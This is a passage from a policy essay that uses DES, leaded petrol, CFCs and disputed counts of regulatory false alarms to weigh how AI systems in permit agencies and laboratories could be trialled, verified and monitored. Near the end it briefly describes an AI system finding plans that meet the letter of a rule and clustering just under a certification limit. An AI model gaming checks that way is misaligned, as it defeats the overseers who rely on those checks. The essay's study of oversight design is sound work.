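DES shows that a trial can miss a drug's harm entirely. The cancer developed in the patients' daughters, about two decades after their mothers' treatment. About one exposed daughter in 1,000 developed it, so even a study that followed 100 daughters to adulthood would probably have found no cases. Doctors in Boston were able to make the connection in 1971 from only eight patients because this cancer was almost unknown in young women. If DES had instead slightly raised the rate of a common cancer, they might never have noticed.

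Trial data from 1953 already showed that DES did not prevent miscarriages in certain groups of women and did them harm. The European Environment Agency suggests that closer attention to whether the drug worked could have prevented some of the daughters' cancers. Until 1962, American law did not require companies to prove that drugs worked. A similar check could be useful for AI. Someone can ask this week whether an experiment needs an unusual laboratory step, even if the verifier can't easily show that the step is safe for three years.

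Regulation of leaded petrol failed for different reasons, since experts predicted the harm before most people had been exposed to it. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe a May 1925 conference in Washington, held after lead had poisoned workers making the additive. A Yale physiologist warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. A health official, who was also a paid consultant to the manufacturer, replied that 27 months of public use "should have sufficed" to reveal any poisonings.

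A committee then studied 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers for seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep investigating. The government never did, and for the next 40 years the manufacturers paid for all the studies of the additive. The seven-month finding came to support a conclusion about decades of exposure, despite the committee's warning.

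The manufacturers' main researcher, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant. Both groups had lead in their bodies, so he concluded that lead was natural and fairly harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people in general carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, which meant Kehoe's comparison group had been exposed too. Permit agencies could have the same problem, because if they all adopt AI systems, no agency will be left to show what officials' skills would have been without AI.

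The phase-out owed something to luck, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet new pollution rules. American courts also helped by allowing regulators to count lead from petrol together with lead from other sources, much like the running total of carbon emissions described earlier. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half and the average amount in people's blood fell by 37%. Leaded petrol was largely gone from the American market by 1986, and Europe had banned it by 2000, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*.

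Thomas Midgley, the chemist who found the lead additive, also developed CFCs. They seemed much safer than the gases they replaced because they hardly react with anything. That stability lets them drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, before anyone had seen the damage.

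Historians of the episode disagree about what followed. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, call it an immediate global response, while the European Environment Agency describes regulatory neglect until there was firm evidence of actual damage. Sweden and the United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole, but the worldwide treaty came two years after that report. The monitoring also fell short. A satellite programme had detected the ozone loss earlier, but researchers set the readings aside as suspect, and the discovery came from an experiment with another purpose.

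This is still the best of the three outcomes. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) credits the treaty with the ozone layer's recovery and with delaying climate tipping points, since CFCs also warm the planet. The first version only halved the use of the main CFCs, and governments tightened it as evidence came in and substitutes improved. They could learn as they went because the ozone layer repairs itself once the chlorine declines. Governments can't do this with an escaped organism, because infections keep increasing while they negotiate.

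The EU's test for very persistent, very bioaccumulative substances would not clearly have flagged DES, leaded petrol or CFCs. DES did its damage through medical treatment rather than through the environment. Lead never breaks down, but the test covers only organic and organometallic compounds, and burning the petrol turns the additive into inorganic lead. CFCs last for decades in the air but don't build up in fish. A broader rule against releasing anything that nobody can recover would have flagged both lead and CFCs, but it would also have flagged a great many other things.

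### Counting false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation worry that governments will also act against harmless things. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* (2002), a review of the European Environment Agency's first volume, says the precautionary principle represents "the cowardice of a pampered society". The volume contained only cases where governments had acted too late, so it could not show how often they act against harmless things.

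Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap in the second volume. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, they collected 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation and accepted only four as false alarms. The risk was real in about a third of the cases, and the science was still unsettled in another third. They counted the rest as false alarms only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist.

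The four were warnings on the sweetener saccharin, American delays in allowing food irradiation, extra maize planting against a crop disease that did not return, and mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. The flu programme began after a new strain, similar to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918–1919, infected soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, one of whom died. The government set out to vaccinate everyone in the country and reached 40 million people, but the epidemic never came.

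One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer signal. Some other advisers thought distributing it would then take too long, the same problem as with the infected laboratory worker. The government set aside $135 million for the vaccine, and the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. On money alone, the programme was worthwhile if it had more than about a 3.5% chance of preventing another pandemic of that size. The decision may therefore have been reasonable even though the alarm was false, but this calculation leaves out the people who died because of the vaccinations.

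The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, attacked Hansen and Tickner's count of false alarms in an article published by Cambridge Network. It complained mainly that their definition excludes most of what people mean by a false alarm. For example, they leave out the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because no regulator restricted the vaccine, even though frightened parents kept their children from having it. Some of the unsettled cases, including mobile phones, now look more like false alarms. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

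The critics are right that four in 88 is not the false-alarm rate of precautionary regulation, because the 88 are cases that attracted complaints and nobody has counted all the precautionary rules governments have made. But critics had every reason to put forward their best examples, and about 29 of the 88 still turned out to involve real risks. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to vested interests. The history of leaded petrol supports that explanation but doesn't resolve the objection about the definition.

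A verifier's false alarms would be harder still to count. If it refuses a laboratory step, nobody finds out whether the step would have done harm. When the possible harm is small, operators could let people carry out a random sample of the refused steps under supervision, but they couldn't do this with the most dangerous steps.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The AI Now Institute (2024) finds the question of whether AI needs an FDA unhelpful, and instead draws lessons from the FDA's history about checking products before sale. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark also debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, who stresses experimentation, competition and practical obstacles. The statistics of drug trials depend on some facts about drugs, whatever institution a government chooses.

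Each patient in a trial takes the same drug and reacts more or less independently, so 100 patients amount to nearly 100 separate tests. A hundred agencies that use one AI model are much less independent. If the model gives bad advice about a kind of permit application that nobody submits during the year, all 100 agencies will finish the year without trouble, then all give the same bad advice once such applications arrive. Developers may also replace the model before the year is over, and evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one.

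The harm in a drug trial also falls mostly on the patients who agreed to take part. Suppose a regulator ran a trial in which 100 laboratories used an AI system for a year, and the system gave each of them a 1% chance of causing an outbreak. The trial would have a 63% chance of causing at least one outbreak, which is the harm it was meant to rule out.

Companies that sell chemicals may look for gaps in the rules. When manufacturers first replaced asbestos, they used other fibrous minerals that shared some of its dangerous properties, such as fibre size. A company might take years to find a substitute that meets the letter of a rule. An AI system that ranks thousands of plans could itself find one that does so in an afternoon, without any intention to deceive.

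AI has one advantage over drugs in handling delayed harm. Doctors had to notice the DES cancers and trace them to prescriptions from twenty years earlier. The operators of an AI system can record everything it recommends, search those records for similar cases and switch off every copy they control the same day. The Medicare breach showed that such a search can still take weeks.

### What operators could borrow

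A limited trial would suit the agency. Ten offices chosen at random could use the AI system for a year while similar offices worked without it, and examiners could test officials' unaided work in both groups. The harm would stay within ten offices and develop slowly enough to reverse. A trial at the laboratory could give useful evidence about fires and spills, which are local and quickly noticed, but not about outbreaks.

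Granting permission before the proof is available could also work for the agency, provided the permission ended automatically if the proof did not arrive. The operators would have to keep enough trained officials throughout to make ending the permission realistic.

Long follow-up is worthwhile in both cases if someone other than the developer pays for it and keeps the records. The lead manufacturers' 40 years of research are a good reason to require this independence. The agency should keep testing its officials after it stops using an AI system, because the last people who learned the job without AI may soon retire. The laboratory's records would need to show who received each sample and result, as well as what the AI system approved.

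Of these instruments, restricting a property is the closest to what a short-window verifier can do. Chemists can measure a chemical's half-life without knowing what disease it might cause, and a verifier might likewise be able to show that nothing leaving the laboratory this week can reproduce. Like the sealed-storage rule, this approach needs no model of the next three years, but it depends on someone choosing the right property, as CFCs show. A rule that also covered anything people can copy would stop the laboratory from publishing its results.

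Any such rule also needs a margin. A chemical with a half-life of 59 days in water passes the EU's test for that property, although it lasts almost as long as one that fails. Regulators can tolerate a few such chemicals because chemists don't usually design molecules to land just under the limit. If an AI system's plans begin to cluster just under its limit, the operators should stop renewing the certificate until they understand why.
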